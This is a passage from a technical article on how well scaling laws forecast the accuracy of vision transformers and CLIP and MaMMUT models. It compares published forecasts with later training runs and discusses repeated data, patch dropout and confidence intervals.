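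Accuracy on Kinetics 400, a test of recognizing human actions in video, rose more modestly, from 86.5% to 88.0% with frozen features. In segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, ViT-22B beat ViT-G by 2.3 points when researchers fine-tuned both on a sixteenth of the training images, but the two were about equal when they used all the images. A larger vision transformer can therefore still be better on many tasks, but nobody could have worked out how much better from its ImageNet score.

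### Limits in the models and their training

The narrowness of ImageNet can't explain why ObjectNet gains also slowed. One possible explanation is that ViT-22B was too large for its compute budget, meaning it trained too briefly for its size.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues studied how the best design of a vision transformer changes with compute. They considered its width (how many numbers represent each patch), its depth (how many layers it has) and the size of the MLP, a small network inside each layer. For any one of these dimensions, $x$, they modelled the error at training compute $t$ as

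$$E = \alpha x^{-p} + (\beta x^{q} + \xi)\,t^{-r} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the loss in performance from making $x$ too small. The second shrinks as compute grows but increases with $x$, because a larger model sees fewer images for the same compute. The best value of $x$ balances the two terms and grows as $t^{r/(p+q)}$.

They estimated these growth exponents by varying one dimension at a time while keeping the other two large. The exponents were about 0.6 for the MLP, 0.45 for depth and 0.22 for width. A separate search over small models, each trained on 600 million samples, supplied a starting design. The whole procedure took 115 training runs.

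Scaling the starting design up to ViT-g/14's compute budget gave a model with 428 million parameters, called SoViT-400m. The final run used roughly a thousand times the compute of the small run it started from. However, the prediction also relied on growth exponents measured partly from runs of models with over a billion parameters.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then trained SoViT-400m and compared it with ViT-g/14, which had used about the same amount of training compute:

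| | SoViT-400m/14 | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 428 million | 1,011 million |
| Training samples seen | 40 billion | 16 billion |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet, 10-shot | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| ObjectNet, linear probe | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Segmentation quality | 43.7 | 44.8 |

The prediction from small runs was useful. It led to SoViT-400m, a design that nobody had trained at that scale, which matched ViT-g/14 on ImageNet with less than half the parameters and less than half the compute to run. The match does not show that the predicted design was the best one, because SoViT-400m should have beaten ViT-g/14 if the larger model's shape had been clearly wrong for its budget. SoViT-400m was worse at segmentation, perhaps because the researchers had optimized its design for 10-shot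 classification.

A smaller version, SoViT-150m, provides the stronger test. It reached 78.5% in the 10-shot test, compared with 76.6% for a standard ViT-B/14 trained with the same compute. The researchers also retrained it with each dimension a little larger or smaller, adjusting the training length to keep total compute fixed. Accuracy dropped, most when they changed the width. They did not run this check on SoViT-400m.

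According to their rule, the best number of parameters grows only about 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. ViT-22B used about 14 times the compute of SoViT-400m, and for that budget the rule gives a model of about 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 200 billion samples. ViT-22B had 18 times as many parameters and was trained on less than a tenth as many samples. It was therefore far from compute-optimal by this rule, and its modest gains are weak evidence of what the best model at that budget could do.

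That calculation extrapolates the rule by a factor of 14. The rule also assumes an unlimited supply of new images, but training on 200 billion samples would mean showing the model each of its 4 billion images 50 times. L/16 got worse after about that many repetitions of 30 million images, though a larger dataset may allow more repetitions before this happens.

Distillation results also suggest that parameter count was not the main constraint on ImageNet accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues used ViT-22B to train smaller models by distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large one's output probabilities. A B/16 model with 86 million parameters reached 88.6% this way, compared with 86.6% for the B/16 that Zhai and colleagues had trained and fine-tuned in the ordinary way. At least two points of the second model's error therefore came from how it was trained rather than from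 its size.

The training objective could also impose a limit. ViT-22B learned to predict which of about 30,000 labels applied to an image, and features that serve this purpose may leave out information that other tasks need. Djolonga and colleagues tested it on a group of tasks that depend on the structure of a scene, such as counting objects and judging distances. These were the average scores:

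| Method | Score on structured tasks |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 35.7% |
| Linear probe on features from all layers | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 61.8% |

The earlier layers evidently hold useful information about these tasks that a linear classifier can't extract from the last one. On ImageNet, fine-tuning raises ViT-22B's accuracy only about one point above its linear probe, so the training objective seems to limit it much less there. CoCa, a 2.1-billion-parameter model, had a different objective that used captions as well as labels, but its 91.0% on ImageNet was no higher than the level where the other models stopped.

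### Error floors in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images offer a way to look inside a floor, because researchers can follow individual questions as the models grow. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 such models, whose language components ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images and presented the images at several sizes. Their formula for the error rate is

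$$L = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the language component and $R$ is the number of visual tokens, the pieces into which the model divides the image. This is a scaling law for using finished models, not for training them. It fits reasonably well overall, explaining about 90% of the variation in error across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size.

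The fitted floors fall into two groups. Zhao and Dang's team fitted the formula separately to perception questions, such as reading a sign, and to reasoning questions:

| | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitted floor | 7.3% | 15.5% |
| Fits with a floor of 1% or less | 72% | 53% |
| Fits with a floor of 20% or more | 20% | 33% |

Results on individual questions give little reason to believe that unlimited scale would remove nearly all the error, although more than half of the fits in each column imply this because they have practically no floor. Zhao and colleagues tracked 19,890 pairings of one question with one model series. In 30.7% of them, the models' accuracy averaged below 20% across all sizes, which is no better than guessing among five options. On these questions, the average probability that models assigned to the right answer rose by only 0.014 from the quarter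 of configurations with the least compute to the quarter with the most, compared with 0.239 on questions of intermediate difficulty.

A power law fitted to the average error can easily miss questions that are not improving, because the average falls smoothly as long as enough of the others are. Each series also contained only four to six model sizes, too few to estimate an error floor well. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a question that every tested model gets wrong may become easy for a later one, and results from the study's largest models could not show whether it would.

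The fitted floors varied more with the skill a question required than with the type of scene in the image. Across 33 combinations of the two, skill accounted for 37% of the variation and type of scene for 8%. Most combinations that involved reading text or identifying objects had floors near zero, but reasoning about a scene in aerial and satellite images had a floor of 78%. A single floor for a benchmark is therefore an average over its questions, and a different mix of questions would give a different ceiling for the same models.

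## The 2022 CLIP forecasts and the models trained afterwards

CLIP models offer a better test of scaling laws than Google's larger vision transformers, which had no published forecast. In December 2022, Cherti and colleagues published accuracy forecasts for two CLIP models, ViT-g/14 and ViT-G/14, and members of the same team later trained both. The ViT-g/14 run closely matched the setup its forecast described, but the ViT-G/14 run differed so much from the assumed setup that whether its forecast was accurate depends on how one counts the run's compute.

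### How CLIP works

A CLIP model contains two networks. The image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns a picture into an embedding, a list of at least several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings measures how well the caption fits the picture.

Training uses large batches of pictures with their captions from the web. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$, and converts these into the probability that picture $i$ belongs with its own caption:

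$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes similar scores. The loss is the average of $-\log p_i$, combined with the same quantity for captions choosing among pictures. This is a contrastive loss, because the model has to pull matching pairs together and push the others apart.

A model that guesses at random has a loss of $\log N$, or about 11.3 for a batch of 79,000. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022), an account of training three large CLIP models, reports that unstable runs got stuck at a loss of 11, which means they had lost nearly everything they had learned. Because the loss depends on $N$, it is also hard to compare between models with different batch sizes. Accuracy on a fixed test avoids this problem.

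To test zero-shot classification on ImageNet, researchers write captions such as "a photo of a dog" for each of its 1,000 classes and average the embeddings of each class's captions. The model then assigns each picture to the class whose average embedding is most similar to the picture's. In a related test, retrieval, the model ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to a caption and succeeds if the right picture is in the top five.

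### The training runs and the fitted line

Cherti and colleagues trained their models with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of OpenAI's training code. They used three datasets from LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets. The largest, LAION-2B, has 2.3 billion pictures with English captions, and the other two have 400 million and 80 million.

Each CLIP model takes the name of its image encoder, but the parameters and operations below include the text encoder:

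| Model | Parameters | Billion multiply-adds per sample | Longest run in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 151 million | 7 | 34 billion samples |
| B/16 | 150 million | 21 | 34 billion |
| L/14 | 428 million | 88 | 34 billion |
| H/14 | 986 million | 191 | 34 billion |
| g/14 | 1.37 billion | 291 | 13 billion |
| G/14 | 2.54 billion | 533 | none |

The researchers trained each of the three smallest models on all nine combinations of three datasets and three run lengths (3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen). They trained H/14 and g/14 only once each because those models needed so much compute. The 29 runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours, and H/14 accounted for more than a fifth of that.

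L/14's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet shows why run length and dataset size have to grow together:

| Samples seen | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.1% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| 13 billion | 64.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 34 billion | 64.8% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

In runs of 13 billion samples or fewer, the largest dataset gave no advantage over the middle one. It helped only in the longest runs, so researchers who stopped at 13 billion samples could have concluded that 400 million pairs were enough.

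The line that Cherti and colleagues fitted to the compute frontier is a pure power law, with no error floor. For ImageNet, the peer-reviewed version by Cherti and colleagues gives

$$E = 5.86\,C^{-0.11}$$

where $C$ is billions of multiply-adds per sample times samples seen. The rounded formula is too crude for checking a forecast. For g/14 at 34 billion samples it gives an error of 21.8%, whereas the researchers' own forecast was 20.9%. Because $C$ is around $10^{13}$, a change of 0.001 in the exponent changes the predicted error by 3%.

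Ratios between the published forecasts avoid this difficulty. Cherti and colleagues predict that g/14 will have an error of 20.9% at 34 billion samples and 19.3% at 68 billion. Halving compute therefore multiplies error by about 1.08, so the unrounded exponent must be close to 0.111.

### Different exponents for different datasets

Cherti and colleagues also fitted this kind of line to OpenAI's original CLIP models, which had learned from 400 million private image-text pairs:

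| Test | Exponent, OpenCLIP on LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet variants, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| MS-COCO, image retrieval | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Flickr30K, image retrieval | 0.19 | 0.10 |

OpenAI's models improved faster with compute on classification, and the LAION models improved faster on retrieval. A difference in general training quality would probably favour the same models on both kinds of test.

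The two ImageNet lines aren't fully comparable because they use different selections of runs. OpenAI's line uses three vision transformers, B/32, B/16 and L/14, all trained on about 13 billion samples, while the OpenCLIP line follows the frontier over many run lengths. Comparing B/32 with L/14 at 13 billion samples gives an exponent of 0.16 for OpenAI and 0.13 on either of the two larger LAION datasets. The selection of runs therefore explains some of the gap between the exponents, but less than half. OpenAI's B/32 scored 63.4%, almost the same as the 63.2% for the B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs, but its L/14 led by 2.5 points.

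Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data. OpenAI may have collected pictures that resemble ImageNet's, whereas LAION used one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models to select web pictures that matched their captions well, which could favour retrieval. Changes in batch size had too little effect to explain the difference. The design of the image encoder is also an unlikely cause, because OpenAI's older convolutional models, trained on the same private data, followed the same pattern as its other CLIP models. Filtering web data in several ways and measuring a scaling exponent for each would test the explanation directly.

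Later models show that the dataset can matter a lot even when model size and run length are fixed. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a B/16 that reached 73.5% after 13 billion samples from DataComp-1B, another public collection. A B/16 trained for as long on LAION-2B had reached 68.1%. On the OpenCLIP line, an improvement that large would take about five times the compute. Mintlify lists an L/14 trained on DataComp-1B at 79.2%, above the much larger g/14 trained on LAION-2B.

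Labels helped even more. CoCa, trained partly on captions made from the labels of Google's JFT-3B, reached 86.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after about 33 billion samples. JFT has counterparts for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. According to the fitted line, a LAION model would need about 12 times the compute of a G/14 trained on 68 billion samples to reach the same accuracy.

### What the team forecast, and when

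The forecast ImageNet accuracy was 79.1% for g/14 at 34 billion samples. At 68 billion samples, it was 79.7% for H/14, 80.7% for g/14 and 81.9% for G/14. Cherti and colleagues deliberately kept these extrapolations short because they expected a power law to break down eventually. The runs used for the fit spanned a factor of about 300 in compute. G/14 at 68 billion samples needed 5.6 times as much compute as the largest of those runs, and g/14 at 34 billion needed 1.5 times as much.

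The g/14 forecast counts as a forward forecast. Beaumont had already predicted in September 2022 that a g/14 trained on 32 billion samples would beat H/14, but he gave no number. The date of the longer g/14 run is unclear, but its result seems to have come out after G/14's. Ecosyste.ms' *open_clip*, a copy of the OpenCLIP project's README, still describes H/14 as the second-best open model, behind G/14, although the longer g/14 run in the same list scored higher than H/14. That description probably predates the g/14 result.

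The timing was tighter for G/14. LAION (2023) put the first files in the model's public repository on 23 January 2023, less than two months after the forecast. At the reported speeds, the main part of training takes 11 to 15 days without interruptions. Training could have been under way when the forecast appeared, but the model's final accuracy was almost certainly still unknown.

The G/14 forecast was for a longer run than the one that took place, so it still falls short of a clean forward forecast. The curve came before the run, but adjusting for the run's actual length requires hindsight. Mitchell Wortsman, who announced G/14, and Jenia Jitsev, who ran the longer g/14 training, had also both worked on the forecast, though neither could have changed it once it was public.

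### ViT-g/14 at 34 billion samples

The longer g/14 run used 34.5 billion samples from LAION-2B and a batch of 88,800 pairs, according to a copy of its model card in the documentation of the PaddleNLP software library. It reached 78.4%, or 78.5% according to the OpenCLIP README, so its gain over H/14 was between a third and a half of the forecast 1.1 points.

Chance may account for some of the shortfall. Cherti and colleagues trained B/32 twice with the same settings and got 63.28% and 63.67%. A difference of that size would change the share of the gain achieved by about a third. Larger models may vary less, but nobody seems to have tested this by training g/14 twice.

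The line itself can be rebuilt from the published forecasts and set against the largest runs on LAION-2B:

| Model | Samples seen | Accuracy on the line | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | 13 billion | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| L/14 | 34 billion | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| g/14 | 13 billion | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| H/14 | 34 billion | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| g/14 | 34 billion | 79.1% | 78.4% |

L/14 and g/14 were both further below the line after longer training. This is common because the frontier describes models that grow along with their training. L/14's error was 7.8% lower with 34 billion samples than with 13 billion. Applying the same relative reduction to the error of the shorter g/14 run gives an accuracy of 78.5%, almost exactly what the longer run achieved.

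This rule would have made a better forecast, but it is easy to pick the right rule once the result is known. Using B/16's improvement over the same interval would have given 78.2%, and using B/32's would have given 79.1%, the same as the original forecast. The rule also does not explain H/14, which was on the line at 34 billion samples, so a larger model trained for just as long should not have been too small for its budget.

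The text encoder may be part of the explanation. It grows from 124 million parameters in L/14 to 354 million in H/14, but stays the same size in g/14, where only the image encoder grows, from 632 million parameters to just over 1 billion. A formula based on total compute treats both steps alike. Cherti and colleagues suggest that the two encoders may need separate scaling laws. Repeated data may also contribute, since 34 billion samples amount to about 15 passes through LAION-2B. Other researchers refitted the CLIP curves in 2025.

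The forecast also applied only to a "well-tuned" g/14. The actual run used twice the learning rate of H/14 and of the shorter g/14 run, and a different setting might have done better. That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a miss to poor tuning. A forecast for specific training settings would have been more useful.

### ViT-G/14 at half the samples

*Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) reports that G/14 reached 80.1%, 1.8 points below the forecast of 81.9%. But the forecast assumed 68 billion samples, and the main phase of training used 32 billion. Halving the samples to 34 billion raises the predicted error by a factor of 1.08, from 18.1% to 19.5%, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 80.5%.

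The run also used patch dropout, which none of the fitted runs had used. During the main phase, the training code removed a random half of the patches from every picture. The image encoder performs roughly nine tenths of a G/14 model's operations, so this cut the compute per sample by about 45%. The main phase therefore used about half the compute of a full run on 34 billion samples. Multiplying the error by 1.08 again gives a forecast of about 79.0%.

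Dropping patches means the model doesn't train on whole images, so Wortsman added a short stage of training on them after the main phase. The first run of this stage reached 79.43%, and two more with different settings reached 79.45% and 79.2%. Averaging the weights of the three resulting models gave 80.1%.

The table compares each stage with the forecast for all the compute used up to that point, including every tuning run that contributed to the final model:

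| Stage | Forecast from compute used | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 79.0% | 79.07% |
| First tuning run on whole pictures | 79.2% | 79.43% |
| Average of three tuned models | 79.7% | 80.1% |

Counted this way, the forecast was accurate to within 0.1 points for the main phase, and the final model beat it by 0.4 points. The main phase used slightly less compute than the longer g/14 run but scored about 0.6 points higher, so g/14's shortfall doesn't show that the line had already flattened at that amount of compute.

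The forecast does much worse when training is measured in samples. The README cites research in which dropping half to three quarters of the patches made training two to three times faster with no loss of accuracy. If that held for G/14, the main phase was as good as an ordinary run on 32 billion samples and should have reached about 80.3%. G/14 fell 1.2 points short of that and achieved less than half of the forecast gain over H/14.

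Dropping patches probably lowered accuracy by an amount between these extremes. Training on a couple of billion whole pictures raised accuracy by almost 0.4 points, about twice what the line predicts for the added compute, so accuracy after the main phase was evidently lower than it could have been. Measuring the loss would require a second G/14 trained on whole pictures throughout, which would have been slow. On the same number of GPUs, training processed 20.4 samples per second per GPU with whole pictures and 46.9 with half the patches dropped.

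Results for retrieval were similar. The forecast for G/14 on MS-COCO was 77.0% at 68 billion samples, which falls to 75.7% at half the compute and 75.0% at the compute actually used. The final model scored 74.9%, up from 73.4% for H/14.

### What counts as the same recipe

A scaling law forecasts the result of one way of training, and G/14's training changed in several respects besides patch dropout:

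| Setting | H/14 | G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 79,000 | 160,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Warm-up, in steps | 2,000 | 13,000 |
| Patches removed in main phase | none | half |
| Final model | one run | average of three |

Some of these changes were necessary to train the model at all. The larger model, batch and learning rate together made early training unstable, so Wortsman lengthened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Forecasters can reasonably allow for such fixes, since every large run needs some.

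The effect of the larger batch is harder to classify. In control experiments by Cherti and colleagues, increasing the batch size from about 32,000 to about 86,000 raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Doubling it again could have added a few more tenths of a point, enough to bring a result that was slightly below the forecast up to it.

Averaging the three tuned models added 0.65 points to the best one's score, but this gain should not count towards the scaling law because the researchers had not used averaging on the smaller models in the fit. They could probably have raised those models' scores too, which would have moved the whole line. The gain is also hard to predict. For ConvNeXt-XXLarge, a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, averaging two versions gave a score of 79.4%, only 0.1 points above the better one.

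The final score is also a biased test of a forecast, because Wortsman wanted to pass 80% and would likely have kept working if the score had been lower. When the first tuning run fell short, Wortsman tried twice more and then averaged the results. This is a sensible way to build a good model, but the 79.07% from the main phase is the better number for testing a forecast. The score also depends on the test setup. A different set of captions raised the final model's score to 80.3%, and a different image size raised it to 80.4%.

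G/14 improved more on harder pictures than any of these adjustments would predict. Its average accuracy on five variants of ImageNet was 75.4%, up from 71.1% for H/14. Extrapolating from H/14 with the fitted exponent of 0.13 gives 73.6% for the compute actually used and 74.7% for a full run on 34 billion samples. Almost half of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 59.2% to 69.3%. G/14 gained 2.1 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

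## The 2025 CLIP and MaMMUT forecasts

The 2022 CLIP line was based on only three run lengths, and its longest runs repeated their data many times. In 2025, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, including some of the 2022 researchers, fitted new curves using many more short runs. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* forecast the accuracy of CLIP and a related type of model called MaMMUT after training on 12.8 billion samples. The forecasts were too high by 0.4 points for CLIP and 1.7 points for MaMMUT.

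### How MaMMUT differs from CLIP

CLIP learns only to match pictures with captions. *MaMMUT* (Kuo, Piergiovanni and colleagues, 2023) added a second task, writing the caption. A MaMMUT model has an image encoder and a single text network that processes every caption twice. In one pass, the text network has no access to the picture and turns the whole caption into an embedding for the usual contrastive loss. In the other, it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the image features and the preceding tokens, and is trained with an ordinary language-model loss. Nezhurina and colleagues added the two losses with equal weight.

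A model can often match a caption to its picture from one or two details, but the captioning loss depends on every word. MaMMUT may therefore learn more from each picture, though it also needs more compute. The smallest MaMMUT model, S/32, takes 2.5 times as many operations per sample as the CLIP model of the same name. For L/14 the ratio is only 1.2, because the image encoder accounts for most of the operations in larger models.

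### The runs and the formula

Nezhurina and colleagues combined five model sizes with three patch widths, which gave 15 configurations, and used 11 run lengths from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run. Tuning matters most for short runs, since a batch of 90,000 pairs would give a run of 1.28 million samples 14 training steps. The best runs of that length used batches of 512.

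The researchers used three public datasets of about 1.4 billion image-text pairs each: DataComp-1.4B, DFN-1.4B and Re-LAION-1.4B, a cleaned-up version of the dataset behind the 2022 forecasts. The longest training runs went through each dataset about twice. The researchers stopped there so that repeated data would not affect the fit.

Their formula has the same four constants as the 2021 one for vision transformers. For zero-shot error on ImageNet after training on DataComp-1.4B, the fits to the compute frontier are

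$$E_{\text{CLIP}} = 57.9\,(C+d)^{-0.227} + 0.111$$

$$E_{\text{MaMMUT}} = 80.0\,(C+d)^{-0.233} + 0.076$$

where $C$ is training compute in GFLOPs (billions of operations). The published values of $d$ are 18.4 and 19.1, which make sense only as natural logarithms. Taken literally, 18.4 would give the smallest CLIP run an error of over 170%. As a logarithm it stands for about 100 million GFLOPs and gives an error of 99%.

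### Held-out runs

The researchers ran held-out tests with two compute thresholds, 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, fitting the formula only to runs below each threshold. The table gives predicted accuracy with 95% confidence intervals. Every run used 3.07 billion samples except the first MaMMUT run, which used 1.28 billion.

| Held-out run | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
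| CLIP L/16 | 74.7% (73.8–75.5) | in the fit | 76.1% |
| CLIP L/14 | 75.3% (74.4–76.2) | 75.9% (75.1–76.6) | 76.6% |
| CLIP H/14 | 77.3% (76.1–78.4) | 77.9% (77.0–78.9) | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT L/14, shorter run | 74.3% (73.7–74.8) | in the fit | 74.9% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 77.3% (76.5–78.1) | 77.7% (77.1–78.3) | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 79.7% (78.7–80.7) | 80.1% (79.3–80.9) | 79.5% |

With the higher threshold, no prediction was off by more than 0.7 points. The errors for MaMMUT were also fairly small compared with the predicted gains. The best MaMMUT model used in that fit had an accuracy of 74.9%, so the formula predicted gains of 2.8 points for L/14 and 5.2 for H/14. The actual gains were 3.5 and 4.6.

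The CLIP forecasts were less useful. The formula predicted 75.9% for L/14, which was below the 76.1% already reached by L/16, one of the models used to fit the formula. The forecast for H/14 was better, with a predicted gain of 1.8 points and an actual gain of 2.3.

### Forecasts for 12.8 billion samples

The final fits include the L/14 runs on 3.07 billion samples, and the forecasts for 12.8 billion samples go about four times beyond those runs in compute:

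| Model | Forecast | Measured | Best model already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 79.6% (78.8–80.4) | 79.2% | 78.4% (H/14) |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 82.0% (81.5–82.6) | 80.3% | 79.5% (H/14) |

The CLIP forecast was off by a third of the gain it predicted. The MaMMUT forecast was off by about two thirds of its predicted gain, and it would have been more accurate to predict no improvement over H/14.

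Neither forecast was published before its result. DataComp reported the CLIP result in 2023, so Nezhurina and colleagues could have known it when they chose their formula. They trained the MaMMUT model themselves and published its forecast and result together. But they reported a clear miss, so they evidently did not adjust the formula to match the result.

### How much repeated data can explain

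Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the error in the MaMMUT forecast to repeated data. In a run of 12.8 billion samples, the model trains on each of 1.4 billion images about nine times, while the forecast assumes that most images are new. However, the CLIP model was trained with just as much repetition, and its result fell within the forecast interval.

They cite an earlier study of CLIP, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024). Goyal's team started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web and kept the 10% whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training samples, models trained on the filtered set scored an average of 7.5 points higher on 18 tests than models trained on the full set. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the full set gave better results.

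They modelled this by letting the exponent of the scaling law shrink with repetition. If $b$ is the exponent for new data, its value after $k$ earlier passes is

$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot 2^{-k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a half-life measured in passes. The best tenth of the data started with an exponent of 0.18 and the fourth-best tenth with 0.10. After four passes, the best data was worth less than the fourth-best had been when new, which implies a half-life of about five passes. With this correction, Goyal and colleagues also got a close fit to the 2022 CLIP models, including those trained on small datasets, although the results were already public.

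Their half-life is for sets of about 13 million pairs, and they argue that it grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For 1.4 billion pairs, it would be hundreds of passes, so nine passes would do almost no harm. Taken at face value, their model is therefore evidence against repetition as the reason MaMMUT missed its forecast. But they warned that their constants might not hold for a dataset 100 times larger. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a much simpler learning problem, also finds that more passes are useful on larger datasets. In one of the cases it covers, though, the useful number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

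A more direct measurement comes from Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained SigLIP models, which are CLIP models with a slightly different contrastive loss, on random subsets of one large web collection. These are the zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet after 10 billion samples:

| Model | 1 billion pairs, seen 10 times | 10 billion pairs, seen once | Increase in error from repetition |
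|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 55.6% | 56.2% | 1.4% |
| L/16 | 65.3% | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| H/14 | 68.5% | 70.4% | 6.4% |

Repeating data hurt the largest model the most. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on text and images together, where repeated and new images gave nearly the same results at the smallest sizes. A fit based mostly on small models may therefore be a poor guide to how repetition will affect a large one.

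If repetition also raised the error of the L/14 models by 2.4%, the CLIP forecast would fall from 79.6% to 79.1%, almost exactly the measured accuracy. The MaMMUT forecast would fall from 82.0% to 81.6%, which is still 1.3 points too high. Even the 6.4% increase for H/14 would lower it only to 80.8%. This correction is rough because Wang and colleagues used unfiltered data in many languages and a different training recipe.

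The H/14 runs suggest where the rest of the miss came from. They were not among the models that Nezhurina and colleagues list as part of their final fits, and they saw each image only about twice:

| Run | Times each image was seen | Accuracy on the final curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP H/14 | 2 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| CLIP L/14 | 9 | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 2 | about 80.5% | 79.5% |
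| MaMMUT L/14 | 9 | 82.0% | 80.3% |

Before heavy repetition began, CLIP was on its curve and MaMMUT was about a point below its own. From the H/14 run to the longer L/14 run, CLIP dropped about 0.5 points relative to its curve and MaMMUT about 0.7. The simplest explanation is that repetition hurt both methods about equally and that the MaMMUT curve was too high to begin with.

Short training could also explain the low MaMMUT H/14 result. The study's estimated best MaMMUT run with that much compute would use a smaller model and about 9 billion samples. But CLIP H/14 was even further from its estimated optimum of about 15 billion samples, and it still matched its curve.

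Repetition may also hurt captioning more than matching. A model that sees a caption nine times can start to memorize its wording, but the matching task changes every time because the other captions in the batch are different. Training MaMMUT L/14 on 12.8 billion distinct pairs would settle the question, but Nezhurina and colleagues had no open dataset that large.

A test that needs less compute would use a method that Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied for language models in *Repetition Mismatch*. They used small training runs to estimate how much of a small, high-quality dataset to mix with ordinary web text in a full run. When they shortened the run but kept the whole dataset, the small runs repeated the high-quality text far less than the full run would. For their largest model, the shortest runs misjudged the best share of web text by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they shrank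 the datasets along with the run, so that the number of repetitions stayed the same, the error fell to 0.10.

For MaMMUT, this would mean training on 3 billion samples from a random subset of about 340 million pairs, so each image appears about nine times. The result would probably overstate the accuracy lost to repetition with 1.4 billion pairs, since repetition does more harm on smaller datasets. If MaMMUT lost no more accuracy than CLIP, that would be strong evidence that captioning is not the cause.

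### Why the confidence intervals were too narrow

Nezhurina and colleagues calculated their intervals from the uncertainty in the formula's four constants. If $J$ lists how much the forecast changes with each constant, and $\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance of the constants, then the variance of the forecast is

$$\sigma^2 = J^\top \Sigma J$$

and the interval extends about two standard deviations to either side. Like a bootstrap interval, it leaves out the scatter of new runs and the chance that the formula has the wrong shape. It also leaves out any change in conditions, such as more repetition.

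The effect of these omissions is visible in the held-out tests. With the lower threshold, four of the six measured accuracies fell outside their 95% intervals. With the higher threshold, one of four did, by 0.1 points. The runs are too few and too closely related to give a precise failure rate, but 95% intervals meant to cover new runs should miss only about one in 20.

The wrong formula can give narrower intervals. When the researchers removed the error floor and refitted the runs below the higher threshold, the forecast for MaMMUT H/14 was 82.4%, with an interval from 82.2% to 82.7%. That interval is less than a third as wide as the one from the formula with a floor, but the forecast was 2.9 points too high.

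The forecast depends heavily on the choice of fit. The researchers also fitted error against the number of samples seen, using the best model of any size at each run length. For MaMMUT at 12.3 billion samples, this curve predicts 79.8% accuracy (interval 79.4% to 80.3%). The measured accuracy of 80.3% at 12.8 billion samples is close to this forecast, and the fit did not account for heavy repetition of samples.

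The two curves can't both be right. The compute curve predicts 81.6% for MaMMUT L/14 after 10.6 billion samples. The best model of any size trained on 12.3 billion samples should do at least as well, but the samples curve predicts nearly two points less. Both forecasts assume little repetition, so repetition can't explain the disagreement. The accurate forecast may have been right by chance, because its curve underestimated how well the model would do on new data, and repeating data then lowered the actual result. Either way, an interval that reflected the uncertainty in the MaMMUT forecast would have had to cover both curves.

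### Where MaMMUT overtakes CLIP

The main purpose of the study was to compare training methods, and for that the order of the curves matters more than their exact height. With the published constants, the predicted errors are:

| Compute (GFLOPs) | CLIP | MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 42.1% | 44.8% |
| 10¹¹ | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 10¹² | 22.0% | 20.4% |

CLIP performs better with little compute and MaMMUT with a lot. Across datasets and tests, Nezhurina and colleagues put the crossover for zero-shot accuracy between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs. The upper end is the compute needed to train a CLIP L/14 on about 600 million samples. Anyone who compared the two methods only in runs below this range would have wrongly picked CLIP for a large run.

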